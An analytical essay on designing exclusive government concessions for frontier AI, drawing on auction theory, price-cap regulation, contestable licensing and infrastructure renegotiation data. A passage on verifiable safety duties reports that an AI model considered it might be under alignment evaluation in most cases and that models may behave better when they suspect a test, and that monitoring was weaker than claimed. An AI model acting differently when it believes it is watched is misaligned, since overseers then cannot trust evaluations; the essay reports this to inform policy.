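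The bidder counting on a price rise has costs of 10,000 million, so it breaks even at b = 908 million a year, ignoring discounting. That undercuts the honest bidder by 92 million a year. If it gets the rise, customers pay about 10,615 million over the ten years, 615 million more than the honest bidder asked for.

If the government never grants the rise, the rival loses about 92 million a year, and dropping the safety work would save slightly more than that. A bidder that plans from the start to drop the safety work after two years if the rise is refused can bid even lower, breaking even at 846 million.

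The winning price also depends on how confident bidders are of a rise. A company that would keep up its safety work with or without a rise can bid 968 million if it puts the chance of one at 30 percent, and 743 million if it puts the chance at 90 percent. An auction between equally efficient companies therefore tends to pick the one that is most optimistic about renegotiating, or best connected. Guasch makes the same point about infrastructure.

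A company can underbid even if it doesn't expect the price to rise. The running example assumes that the holder would spend only 60 million a year on safety if left alone. A bidder planning to spend that little can ask for 960 million, and an honest bidder with the same costs can't match it. If a contract could measure and enforce 70 million of the safety work, the careless bidder's advantage would shrink to the other 30 million, which it could still cut.

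*Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1992) reaches a similar result in theory. When sellers know the quality of what they offer and the buyer does not, the usual auction typically delivers the lowest quality. Under some conditions, the buyer does better by ranking the possible suppliers and making each a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. For an AI concession, the government would name a price that covers the safety work and approach its preferred company first. Alternatively, it could refuse bids below 1,000 million and draw lots among companies that bid exactly that. Both methods require officials to know how much careful work costs, and neither ensures that the winner does it.

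A low bid can still be a good deal for the buyer. The MIT notes describe Britain's computer system for national insurance records, for which Andersen Consulting bid $72 million against a rival's $200 million. The system arrived two years late but was still very cheap. This example is less reassuring for frontier AI, because much of the harm from a poor job would fall on people outside the contract.

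### Giving points for safety

A government that cares about more than price can use a scoring auction, in which each bid earns points for price and for quality. The OECD's *Hearing on the Use of Tenders and Auctions* (2014) gives a successful example from American road repairs. Each contractor bids a price and a number of days. The state puts a dollar value on each day of disruption to drivers, adds the value of the days bid to the price, and picks the lowest total. In California, contracts awarded this way finished 30 to 40 percent faster, and the benefit to drivers outweighed the higher repair bills. In a theoretical analysis, Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that a scoring auction could give the buyer a large part of the gain available from the best possible procedure, while bargaining did less well.

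Willingness to delay may be the easiest thing to score in bids for an AI concession, because a court can count days. Suppose the state values each day of pre-release review at 1 million and the lowest score wins. A company asking for 1,000 million and accepting 30 days of review scores 970. One asking for 1,010 million and accepting 60 days scores 950 and wins. This is the road formula, except that the value of the days is subtracted instead of added. The promise is useful only if the state is willing to use the days, though. A bidder may accept 60 days because it expects hospitals to demand the new model after 20 and the state to end the review early.

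The state could also score a company's safety record, but a poor record may partly reflect more honest reporting. If incidents lower a bidder's score, companies will have a reason to report fewer of them. Outside tests, such as those the US Commerce Department runs, are better evidence, but they cover only the models bidders have during the contest, and the winner will replace its model many times in ten years. In Guasch's view, no infrastructure concessionaire follows its technical proposal for more than six months. Security is a somewhat more durable criterion, since the state can hire people to attack bidders' systems during the contest and write repeat tests into the contract.

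Contests cost more when governments evaluate bids in more detail. The OECD cites estimates from development projects that substantial technical evaluation reduces the number of bidders by 5 to 10 percent and raises procurement costs by 25 to 50 percent. Scoring bids with points also leaves room for favouritism and lawsuits. Guasch would use a simple pass-or-fail test for competence, followed by bidding on one number. If safety were judged this way, companies would have no reason to exceed the passing standard.

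### An auction that rewards exceeding the minimum

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction to address this weakness. In an all-pay auction, every bidder spends its bid whether it wins or loses. Here the bid is the money a company spends on making its model comply with safety rules. The regulator sets a minimum compliance score and bars any model that falls short. It then pairs the remaining models at random, and the one with the higher score in each pair earns its maker a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review. The other company may still sell its model.

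If p is the cost of reaching the minimum and v is what the premium is worth to a company, the company's best spending is

b = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where F(v) is the chance that a randomly chosen rival values the premium less. Everything after p is voluntary. Suppose rivals' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 50 million. A company that values the premium at 40 million expects to beat 80 percent of them and spends 16 million more than the rules require. Under a plain minimum it would spend nothing extra. This is an equilibrium, so no company gains by changing its spending while the others keep to theirs.

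In simulations, the scheme raised spending on compliance by up to about 20 percent and participation by up to about 15 percent compared with a plain minimum. The simulations used assumed distributions of what companies would gain, not data on how real companies behaved.

The result depends on a single score that rises with spending and that the regulator can measure on the same kind of data as the companies. Bornstein and colleagues tested the link between spending and compliance on software that classifies faces by gender. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unfairness between racial groups fell from about 23 to 9. This is reasonable evidence that the link holds for one kind of fairness, but it is little evidence about whether a model would help an attacker or evade its operators. If the score leaves out those risks, a company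 competing for the premium has a reason to move money away from reducing them.

The scheme has many winners, so it is not a concession. A government could, however, make the exclusive right the premium. The winner could not later back out of safety work it had finished before the award, and the losers' models would be safer too. But most of the 100 million in the running example pays for work that must be done every year, such as watching for misuse, and a contest before the award can't ensure that this work gets done.

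### How many companies could bid in late 2026

Bornstein and colleagues point to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which graded eight leading AI companies in late 2025. Any one government has fewer to choose from. Only five developers had agreed to the Commerce Department's tests. A government that wanted a near-frontier model and ruled out Chinese suppliers would probably have four or five candidates, and fewer if some preferred to work on other things, as Naver did in South Korea.

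The OECD cites a theoretical result by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer that one more bidder is worth more to a seller than skill at negotiating. A rough calculation shows how much the number matters here. Suppose each company's yearly cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 900 million and 1,100 million, and the auctioneer lowers the price until one company remains. On average, in millions a year:

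| Bidders | Winning price | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,033 | 67 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5 | 967 | 33 |
| 8 | 944 | 22 |

More bidders bring a better price but leave the holder with less to lose. If neglecting safety carries a 50 percent chance of losing a ten-year right, the holder needs about 33 million a year in rent to make 100 million of safety work worth doing. Five bidders leave just enough rent in the first year, and eight leave too little. A government that wants both strong competition and a holder with something to lose would do better to set the price itself and auction the right for an upfront payment.

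Five bidders may also compete less than their number suggests, because they may collude. American cable franchises attracted about five bidders on average, and the number was falling. According to the MIT notes, collusion was likely once the five largest cable companies held half the national market. AI companies would bid against each other in one country after another, which would make it easy to take turns winning.

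A demanding safety specification can further reduce the number of bidders. When Britain sold regional television franchises in 1991, it required detailed programming plans for each region. In the Midlands and central Scotland, the sole bidder in each region realised that nobody else had prepared such plans and won with an extremely low bid. A government that asks for a thousand pages on safety could likewise end up with one bidder that knows it has no competition.

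Until it makes the award, the government can still choose not to grant an exclusive right. US agencies have bought AI at nominal prices without granting one, though the sellers may expect to charge more later. If several companies will sell at such prices, the state has little need for an auction over price, and can instead set a price that covers the safety work and let the companies compete on what they promise about reviews, inspections and delay.

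That alternative is weaker by the second contest. Eight companies bid to run Britain's National Lottery the first time, but only two bid seven years later, when the first winner had the advantage of having run it.

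## Safety terms that cannot be fully written down or proved

A bidder can promise any amount of safety work, but after it wins the concession, the government can enforce only the promises that a court can check. A court can check whether the company waited 60 days before a release. It would struggle to decide whether the company's staff tested the model thoroughly or followed up every odd result, even if both the company and the government knew that they hadn't. Economists call quality unverifiable when the parties can see it but cannot prove it to a court.

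A ten-year contract for frontier AI would have to cover models that nobody has built and dangers that nobody has thought of. Any such contract will be incomplete, meaning that it cannot specify what each side must do in every situation, and the concession holder decides what happens in the situations it doesn't cover.

### Cutting costs in the gaps

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. Their main example is prisons. A prison manager can look for ways to save money, such as hiring fewer or cheaper guards, and for ways to improve security. The contract neither requires nor forbids these changes, so whoever controls the prison decides whether to make them. A company that has bought the right to run a state-owned prison for some years controls it during that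 time, so the argument also covers concessions.

A private company can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps all the savings, while the public suffers any loss of quality. If it wants payment for an improvement, it has to bargain with the government, and in the model the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both cuts and improvements. The government will weigh the damage before it agrees to a cut, but the manager gets at most half of any gain and so has less reason to look for one.

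Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, c(e) the saving and b(e) the damage to quality. From the country's point of view, more effort is worthwhile until one extra unit, which costs 1, brings in exactly 1 after subtracting the damage:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

A private company ignores b and carries on until c′(e) = 1, so it cuts too much. A public manager stops when

(λ/2) × (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1,

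where λ is the share of the manager's ideas that the government could not use without that manager. Since λ is at most 1, public managers cut too little.

Suppose that e million of effort saves 2√(20e) million a year. The private company then puts in 20 million of effort and saves 40 million, the same amount the holder in the running example would cut from its 100 million safety budget if nobody stopped it. The table gives the country's net gain in millions, after subtracting effort and damage. Light damage is 0.5 million per million of effort, and heavy damage is 2 million.

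| Who decides on the cuts | Light damage | Heavy damage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for the whole country | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| A private company | 10.0 | −20.0 |
| A public manager, λ = 1 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| A public manager, λ = 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

The private company does better than a public manager whom the government can half replace when the damage from its cuts is light, but when the damage is heavy, the cuts leave the country worse off than no cuts at all. Hart and colleagues assume that an extra cut never does more damage than it saves, so the heavy column lies outside their model, although they say such cases are easy to analyse. Frontier AI probably belongs in that column. In the running example, skipping 10 million of tests leads to accidents that cost 50 million.

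The table leaves out improvements to quality, which a private company has at least as much reason to look for as a public manager. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less but that its quality may be better or worse. Public provision is clearly better only if cost cuts do a lot of damage and either improvements hardly matter or public managers have strong incentives to find them. Cuts to AI safety could do a lot of damage, but improvements matter too, because researchers, many of them at AI companies, are still inventing ways to test and monitor models. Their model therefore doesn't settle whether a state-run project would be safer than a private concession.

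Competition can correct a private company's incentives. If customers buy directly, can judge quality and can choose among many suppliers, a company that lowers its quality must also lower its price, so it takes the damage into account. An exclusive concession removes the choice of supplier. Even with a choice, hospitals could not easily judge a model's safety and would have little reason to pay to protect outsiders.

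A sole supplier may also choose the wrong quality for a reason unrelated to courts, which Michael Spence worked out in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). As Joskow explains it, a monopolist considers what better quality is worth to the marginal customer, who would leave if the price rose a little, whereas the country should consider what it is worth to the average customer.

Suppose the holder charges 100 hospitals the same price, and extra testing would cost it 10 million a year. Ninety hospitals would each pay 200,000 more for the testing, but the ten closest to giving up the service would each pay only 50,000 more. If the holder doesn't want to lose those ten, it can raise its price by only 50,000, which brings in 5 million. It therefore skips the tests, although the hospitals together value them at 18.5 million. If instead the ninety would each pay 50,000 more and the ten 200,000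 more, the holder could raise its price by 200,000, collect 20 million and run tests that the hospitals value at only 6.5 million. A monopolist can therefore provide too much quality as well as too little. This calculation leaves out the harm an accident could do to anyone other than the customers.

### What happened to quality under price caps

If the state fixes the price, the holder cannot charge more for better quality. Many regulators do something close to this with a price cap, which limits what a firm may charge and lets it keep any savings from cutting costs. The regulator sets a starting cap and raises it each year by inflation minus X, the productivity gain it expects. With inflation at 3 percent and X at 2 percent, a cap of 100 becomes 101. After about five years, the regulator resets the cap based on the firm's actual costs.

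A firm under a price cap can profit from cutting quality as well as from working more efficiently, which Joskow describes as a widely recognised problem. Because the price is reset every five years, cutting early is more profitable. A holder that drops tests costing 10 million a year in the first year keeps 50 million by the reset, while one that drops them in the fourth year keeps only 20 million. The reset can then make the cut permanent, because the regulator bases the new price on actual costs, which no longer include the tests, and restoring them means charging the hospitals more.

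The evidence from American telephone companies is less gloomy. Many states stopped setting prices to cover a company's costs plus a fair profit, and instead capped prices or let companies share extra profits with customers. *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003) reviewed the research and found that some aspects of service improved while others got worse. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) examined the years from 1991 to 2002 and found that, under the new schemes, companies installed telephones faster, received fewer reports of trouble and had more satisfied customers. But they also met fewer promised installation dates and took longer to fix reported faults.

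Perhaps the companies worked hardest on whatever brought in new customers and neglected repairs, though the missed installation dates do not fit that explanation very well. In any case, customers notice all of these problems within days and regulators can count them, so the telephone studies provide little evidence about quality that nobody can see.

Regulators can do better when they count failures and make companies pay for them. *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka, 2010) found that power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, though they were not necessarily more frequent, and that explicit quality standards offset the effect. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) studied 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between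 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average customer's time without power fell by 40 percent and the number of power cuts fell by 45 percent. Governments may well introduce such rules where service is worst and likely to improve anyway, so the study used a statistical method meant to correct for this.

An AI concession could include the same kind of penalty for every hour that the hospitals' service is down. A penalty for disasters would deter neglect much less, because disasters are rare. If neglect raised the chance of a disaster from 0.1 percent a year to 1 percent, a careless holder would still have about a 90 percent chance of finishing its ten years without one.

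### Cleaner water from private monopolies

The best evidence that a private monopoly can protect people's safety comes from Argentina. Water supply is a natural monopoly, and it has external costs because people who fall ill from dirty water infect others. In the 1990s, private companies took over local water services covering almost 60 percent of the population, mostly through concessions. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared the change in child mortality in municipalities that privatised water with the change in those that kept public or cooperative suppliers. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between places and of nationwide trends. Before privatisation, the two groups had the same mortality rates and trends.

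Water privatisation reduced deaths among children under five by about 8 percent, and by about 26 percent in the poorest municipalities. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell by 18 percent. Deaths from causes unrelated to water, such as accidents and cancer, did not change significantly, so better hospitals or a stronger economy are unlikely to explain the decline. The evidence is strong for a study that could not assign water companies at random.

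In May 1993 a private consortium won the largest concession, a 35-year contract to supply Buenos Aires. The contract required the consortium to connect every household to the water network and 95 percent to the sewers by the end of the contract, and set standards for service and waste treatment. Investment rose from about $25 million a year under the state company to around $200 million. Water connections grew by 30 percent, and about 85 percent of new connections went to lower-middle-income and poor households.

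Galiani and colleagues argue that the fear of falling quality applies only where a contract cannot describe the quality. A water regulator can measure purity, pressure and repair times, and can count how many homes have a tap. The private companies also replaced poor service. In 1990 the state company in Buenos Aires invested less than a fifth of what it needed just to maintain its existing supply. A government that chose one AI supplier over several would be giving up a much better alternative than that state company.

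### Letting a rival bid at any time

If no court can enforce quality, rivals might be able to. Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, propose a licence that gives one company an exclusive right until another company offers to pay more for it. Each round, which could last a year, has five steps:

1. The holder provides high or low quality. The regulator and the other companies can see which, but could not prove it in court.
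2. The holder collects its profit, which is larger if the quality was low.
3. A rival may offer a lump sum for the licence. Bidding costs it a little money.
4. The holder may make a counter-bid.
5. The regulator gives the licence to the higher bidder, which pays what it bid. If the bids are equal, the holder keeps the licence after a year of high quality and loses it after a year of low quality.

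Suppose a careful holder earns a rent of 20 million a year and a careless one earns 120 million, because it saves the whole safety budget. At a discount rate of 0.1, the licence is worth 200 million to a company that plans always to be careful, so the holder and a rival with the same costs would each pay up to that amount. Tied bids go to the holder if it has been careful and to the rival if it has not. A careful holder can therefore match the rival's bid and win, so the rival stays away to avoid the cost of bidding. If the holder has been careless, the rival bids 200 million and wins, because the holder can't profitably bid more. A careless holder thus earns one year's rent, worth 109 million after discounting, and loses a future worth 200 million.

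The regulator has to set the terms so that this comparison favours care. For a rent of R million a year, R/0.1 must be more than (R + 100)/1.1, so the rent must be more than 10 million a year. The rent condition given earlier produces the same figure if a holder that neglects safety is certain to lose its right. With a 5 percent chance of losing the right, the holder needed a rent of 200 million.

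Under the scheme, officials use their judgement only when two bids are equal, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general power to dismiss the holder. A regulator who sided with a careless holder could not protect it completely, since the holder would still have to pay enough to match the rival's bid. Neeman and Orosel, like Guasch, want the licence to go to the company that pays the most for it, because companies competing on promises might not keep them.

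Above all, the result depends on there being a rival that could do the job equally well. If the holder could run the service for 5 million a year less than anyone else, the licence would be worth 50 million more to it, and it could outbid every rival even after a careless year. A rival that expected to lose would not spend money on a bid, so the holder could be careless without risking the licence. AI companies resemble the rivals in the model in that they already provide the same service in other places and want to expand. But they differ in ability, and a company that has spent years working in a country's hospitals has an advantage there.

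Some of that advantage comes from data centres and other assets that the holder has already paid for and a newcomer would have to buy. Neeman and Orosel would make the newcomer pay the departing holder the estimated value of its equipment, which lowers both bids by the same amount and keeps the contest even. The economist Oliver Williamson had objected in 1976 that specialised equipment is hard to value and hard to transfer. Neeman and Orosel concede that these problems may sometimes be too large for their approach.

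The rivals also have to be willing to compete. The model has other equilibria, including one in which no rival ever challenges the first holder, however badly it behaves. Neeman and Orosel rule this out by assuming that rivals judge a holder only on its recent record and treat all companies alike. That is a strong assumption for four or five AI companies, which might collude. A government would also have to give up the fixed ten-year term, which might deter bidders who wanted time to recover their investment.

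American cities, which had no such scheme, hardly ever replaced a cable television company. Neeman and Orosel cite a count by the economist Mark Zupan, who found that local governments removed the existing company in 7 of 3,516 franchise renewal decisions in the 1980s. A federal law of 1984 had made removal harder by requiring a city to find that the company had violated its agreement and then give it a chance to fix the violation.

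Seven in 3,516 is 0.2 percent. If the rent condition uses that as the chance of losing the right, a holder that could save 100 million a year by neglecting safety would need a rent of about 5,000 million a year to stay careful, or five times its total costs. This is only an illustration, because the figure is a rate per renewal and not per breach, and many of the companies may have served their cities well enough. The low rate seems more likely to reflect an empty threat than an effective one, because the law favoured the cable companies and no rival was waiting to match their bids. But the rate alone doesn't prove this, since in Neeman and Orosel's model the threat works perfectly and nobody ever loses a licence.

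### Which AI safety duties a court could check

An inspector of frontier AI can establish a good deal about what the company did but much less about what its model will do, whereas a water inspector can have a sample tested in a laboratory.

| Duty in the contract | What the state could prove | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Run a named test before release | Whether the company ran it, on which model and with what score | Whether the test would catch a real danger |
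| Report incidents | Whether the company kept quiet about an incident it knew of | How many incidents nobody noticed |
| Give inspectors access | Which systems, records and staff they could see, and when | Whether they looked in the right place |
| Delay a release | How many days the company waited | Whether anyone used the days well |
| Supply an aligned model | Almost nothing yet | Whether the model's goals are the ones its makers intended |

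Access is worth demanding even though it doesn't settle the matter. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

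METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. A government signing a ten-year concession could get little assurance from this judgment, because the holder would replace its models with more capable ones every few months.

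Models can also recognise tests. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in a hospital. A clause requiring the concession holder to pass such a test would be easy to enforce, but a pass might be very weak evidence that the model is safe.

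Contestable licensing doesn't solve this problem because it is designed for quality that the regulator and rivals can see but cannot prove. It can tolerate a somewhat unreliable signal if the licence holder earns a higher rent to make up for it, but not a very unreliable one. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a frontier model is aligned, not even the company that built it, so rivals would have no sound basis for a challenge and the regulator would have none for breaking a tie.

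Strict enforcement of the provable duties could even make the holder perform the others less well. Hart and colleagues cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong incentives for one goal can lead people to neglect others. If the contract imposes fines for falling short on 70 million of listed tests but has no enforceable terms for the other 30 million of safety work, the holder has a reason to move its best people onto the listed tests.

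The state could instead employ its own testers to look for signs of misalignment, and leave the holder the work that a contract can describe. In Hart and colleagues' model, public employees have the advantage where cutting corners does the most damage, because they gain little from cutting them. The testers would be no better than METR at detecting what current methods miss, but they would have no incentive to cut the search short.

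### Losing the other companies as a yardstick

Regulators who cannot judge a company on its own can still compare it with others. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposes that the regulator pay each company a price based on the average costs of the other companies. If three suppliers have costs of 1,000 million, 1,030 million and 1,080 million, the cheapest receives 1,055 million and the most expensive receives 1,015 million. No company can raise its own price by exaggerating its costs, and each keeps whatever it saves. According to Joskow, regulators in England and Wales have used such comparisons to choose X in their price caps, and more recent methods also cover quality of service.

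The same method works for claims about safety. If one developer says a test would take six months and two others finish it in three weeks, the regulator knows whom to question. If one company reports 2 incidents a year and companies of a similar size report 40, inspectors should probably look for unreported ones. An inspector could also learn more from the figure of 96 percent for suspected tests by comparing it with figures for other companies' models. With only one supplier, the regulator has to take the holder's word or build enough expertise to contradict it.

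A regulator that compares companies has to allow for differences that are not their fault. A few companies could also agree to keep their standards equally low. And if every company uses the same flawed method, comparing them will not reveal the flaw. So having several suppliers would help a regulator most with costs, timetables and incident reports, and least with alignment, where the methods are in doubt.

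The excluded developers would still publish safety reports and let other governments test their models, and the state could read whatever became public. But it would lose most of its power to make them answer questions, because they would no longer have business in the country to protect. To have something to compare the holder against, the state could pay two of the excluded developers to take the same tests as the holder every year. At 10 million each, that would add 2 percent to the cost of the service, and two possible successors would already know the regulator's tests.

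## What happens after the award: renegotiation

A government may have to renegotiate even well-written safety terms after the award, when it has only one company to bargain with. Renegotiation means a significant change to a concession's terms that the contract did not provide for, so it excludes price rises that follow a contract formula and reviews that the contract schedules. In other industries, renegotiation has often come early and has mostly helped the holder. It is harder to tell how often the public ended up worse off, or whether a state would give up safety terms.

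### Oakland's cable franchise

Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, followed one cable television franchise in Oakland, California, from the bidding through the disputes that followed. In 1970 the city offered a 15-year right to build and run a cable system to whichever company asked for the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The city and the winner would agree later on the price of extra channels and yearly changes to the basic fee. If the company built the system late, it would owe damages, and the city could end the franchise.

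Because the only criterion was the price of the basic fee, a company could bid low on it and hope to earn its money on everything the contest had ignored. According to *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996), Williamson found that this criterion led to misleading and possibly deceptive bidding, and to a defective award.

After the contract began, Oakland and the company disagreed over price, quality and timing. The city had the right to buy the company's equipment and pass it to another operator, but was unable or unwilling to do so. It then had to choose between regulating the company and tolerating a monopoly.

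A state that chose its AI supplier by the price of today's model would repeat Oakland's first mistake, because it would have to negotiate the price of every later model with that supplier.

### Milder findings from other towns

Williamson recognised that one city might not be typical, and later research found better results from franchising. The economist Robin Prager studied 92 Massachusetts communities between 1973 and 1981. Most of their cable contests attracted enough competition, and the winners generally built on time, gave reasonable service and kept price rises modest. Prager called the experience "quite favorable".

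Prager then surveyed officials in 221 communities across the country. They were happier with companies that ran more than twenty cable systems, probably because those companies had a reputation to protect. A frontier AI developer with customers around the world also has a reputation to protect. Officials were also happier where the community had awarded the franchise without a contest. Most seemed pleased overall, but more than a fifth of the communities reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays or poor quality.

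Using data from 66 cable systems, Zupan (1989) found in *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television* that prices were lower where more companies had competed for the franchise. Companies seldom went back on their promises, and when they did ask for new terms, it was usually because of something nobody had foreseen. In separate work, Zupan compared 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones signed at about the same time. Cities almost never replaced the existing company, but the renewed franchises differed much from the new ones on only two of the six terms he examined, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay service.

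Crocker and Masten praised the care of these studies but thought they asked the wrong question. Neither economist compared how well franchising and regulation performed for the same service, so nobody can say whether trouble in a fifth of communities is a good or bad result. Prager did record which communities regulated prices and found their officials less satisfied on five of eight measures. But those communities may have regulated because their cable company was already behaving badly.

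A history by George Priest, cited by Crocker and Masten, gives a rough comparison over time of how American cities bought gas, water and streetcar services in the nineteenth century. Cities signed franchise contracts, usually for 20 to 30 years, but had trouble enforcing them and adapting them to new conditions. They first wrote more detailed contracts. When that failed, they wrote vaguer ones and left prices and details to council subcommittees or boards of arbitrators, which did much the same job as the regulatory commissions that followed in the early 1900s.

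### A thousand concessions in Latin America

The largest body of evidence comes from Guasch, who collected data on more than 1,000 concessions granted between 1985 and 2000. Governments and holders renegotiated 30 percent of them. The rate was 55 percent in transport and 74 percent in water, but only 10 percent in energy and 1 percent in telecommunications. Renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, in contracts meant to run 15 to 30 years.

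Guasch attributes the gap between industries to competition. Telephone and energy companies usually had rivals, so a government could turn to someone else if one of them threatened to leave. Water companies had no rivals, and neither would the holder of an exclusive AI concession. But other differences complicate the comparison. Nearly all the telephone deals were outright sales, and many electricity companies had contracts so generous that they didn't want to reopen them.

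Holders asked for 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments for 26 percent, and the two sides together for the rest. Under price caps, where the holder bears the risk of rising costs, holders made 83 percent of the requests.

The renegotiation rate also varied with the design of the concession:

| Feature | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Award method (without telecommunications) | Competitive bidding, 46% | Direct negotiation, 8% |
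| What bidders competed on | Lowest price to users, 60% | Highest payment to the state, 11% |
| Price rule | Price cap, 42% | Costs plus a fair return, 13% |
| Type of obligation | Amounts to invest, 70% | Results to achieve, 18% |
| Regulator in place | No, 61% | Yes, 17% |
| Where the rules were written | In the contract, 40% | In a law, 17% |

The parties renegotiated 70 percent of the concession contracts that contained an obligation to invest, and a promise to spend 100 million a year on AI safety is an obligation of that kind. They renegotiated contracts that required results much less often, but a state can't yet use such a contract to require alignment, because it can't measure whether a model is aligned.

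The contrasts in the table are all correlations, and the mix of industries could explain most of the gap between direct negotiation and bidding. Most of the directly negotiated concessions were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway, and nearly all the water concessions went through a contest. If every concession had followed the average for its industry, the rates would have been about 20 percent for direct negotiation and 51 percent for bidding. The 8 percent for direct negotiation is therefore weaker evidence against holding a contest than it appears, and Guasch doesn't recommend direct negotiation in any case. A company that bargains alone can get favourable terms at the start and has less to ask for later.

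Guasch also estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Having a regulator lowered the chance of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points. Choosing the holder by the lowest price raised it by 20 to 30 points, and so did a price cap. Competitive bidding and investment obligations each raised it by 10 to 20 points. These estimates are better evidence than the raw rates, but they don't establish causation. The effect of choosing by lowest price weakened when Guasch analysed water and transport separately, and a government that sets up a regulator early may also be more competent in ways the data don't measure.

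Renegotiation usually changed the terms to customers' disadvantage. Prices went up in 62 percent of cases and down in 19 percent. Holders were allowed to delay their investment targets in 69 percent and reduce them in 62 percent, but had to invest sooner in 18 percent. They gained the right to pass more of their costs directly to customers in 59 percent and got a longer concession in 38 percent. These figures cover only changes to the terms, as Guasch left the effect on the quality of service to later research.

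A high bid doesn't rule out renegotiation. In 1996 a consortium offered $1.5 billion for 80 percent of a Mexican railway, three times the next bid, and then could not raise the money. The government secretly let it buy 55 percent for $700 million without reopening the bidding, which cut the price per share by about a third.

A government can also refuse to renegotiate. In 1999 Azurix offered the province of Buenos Aires $277 million for a water concession; the next-highest bid was $15 million. The company soon asked for better terms, but the province held it to its bid. Azurix left in 2002, and the province went back to running the water supply itself.

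### Later counts

The Global Infrastructure Hub studied 146 public-private partnerships around the world that had arranged their financing between 2005 and 2015, and found that 48 of them, or 33 percent, had been renegotiated. That understates the final figure because many of the projects were still young. Among those old enough to judge, 45 percent had been renegotiated by their tenth year.

GI Hub's *Prevalence of renegotiation*, the data appendix to the same study, shows that 25 of the 48 cases were in Latin America, where the count includes a looser practice called rebalancing. Elsewhere the renegotiation rate was about 22 percent. Governments started renegotiations as often as companies did, and prices rose in 13 cases and fell in 10, which is much more balanced than Guasch's results. But six of the ten price cuts were in Brazil, where the government changed electricity tariffs unilaterally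 in 2012, so those six are weak evidence of what governments can get by bargaining.

*The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) puts the Latin American renegotiation rate far higher than the 2004 figures, at 68 percent overall and 87 percent in water, with an average wait of only one year. The paper is a draft and explains little about how the numbers were updated. The figures it reproduces on roads in Chile, Colombia and Peru between 1993 and 2010 are more useful. In Colombia, 21 of 25 road concessions were renegotiated, about 20 times each. The changes cost the state nearly three times the contract's initial value on average, and lengthened concessions by more than six years.

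In Chile the government led 84 percent of the contract changes, mostly to add construction work missing from the original contract. It often paid with money from future budgets, so one government could add work and leave a later government to pay for it. A state could add safety work to an AI concession in the same way, but without a rival to offer a lower price.

### Why some contracts give way

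Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, use a simple model of renegotiation. A company signs a contract before it knows whether its costs will be low or high. The terms let it expect to break even on average, so if its costs turn out to be high, it loses money and tries to force the government to change the terms. It succeeds unless the government manages to enforce the original contract. The chance of renegotiation is

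Pr = (1 − ν − ε) × (1 − θ × π).

Here ν is the chance that costs turn out low rather than high. The term ε is an outside shock to costs or demand, such as a currency collapse, and is negative when the shock is harmful. The chance that enforcement works is π, which rises as the government spends more on enforcement. The quality of the country's institutions is θ, which is close to 1 where officials are efficient and honest.

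If ν = 0.4, ε = 0 and π = 0.5, the chance of renegotiation is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent in a country with θ = 0.8, and 0.6 × 0.85 = 51 percent in one with θ = 0.3. Spending more on enforcement to raise π from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the chance by 14 percentage points in the first country, to 22 percent, but by only 5 points in the second.

In the model, the company discovers its costs once. That is reasonable for a water company, whose pipes will be much the same in year eight as in year two, but an AI company could face new costs with every new model. If the holder in the 36 percent case had its costs redrawn independently each year, its chance of avoiding renegotiation for ten years would be about 1 percent. Independence is a crude assumption, but the calculation shows why a term that suits a water company may be far too long for AI.

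### When a new government wants different terms

A ten-year concession will usually outlast two elections. If each has an even chance of bringing in a new government, the holder has a 75 percent chance of facing officials who didn't sign the contract.

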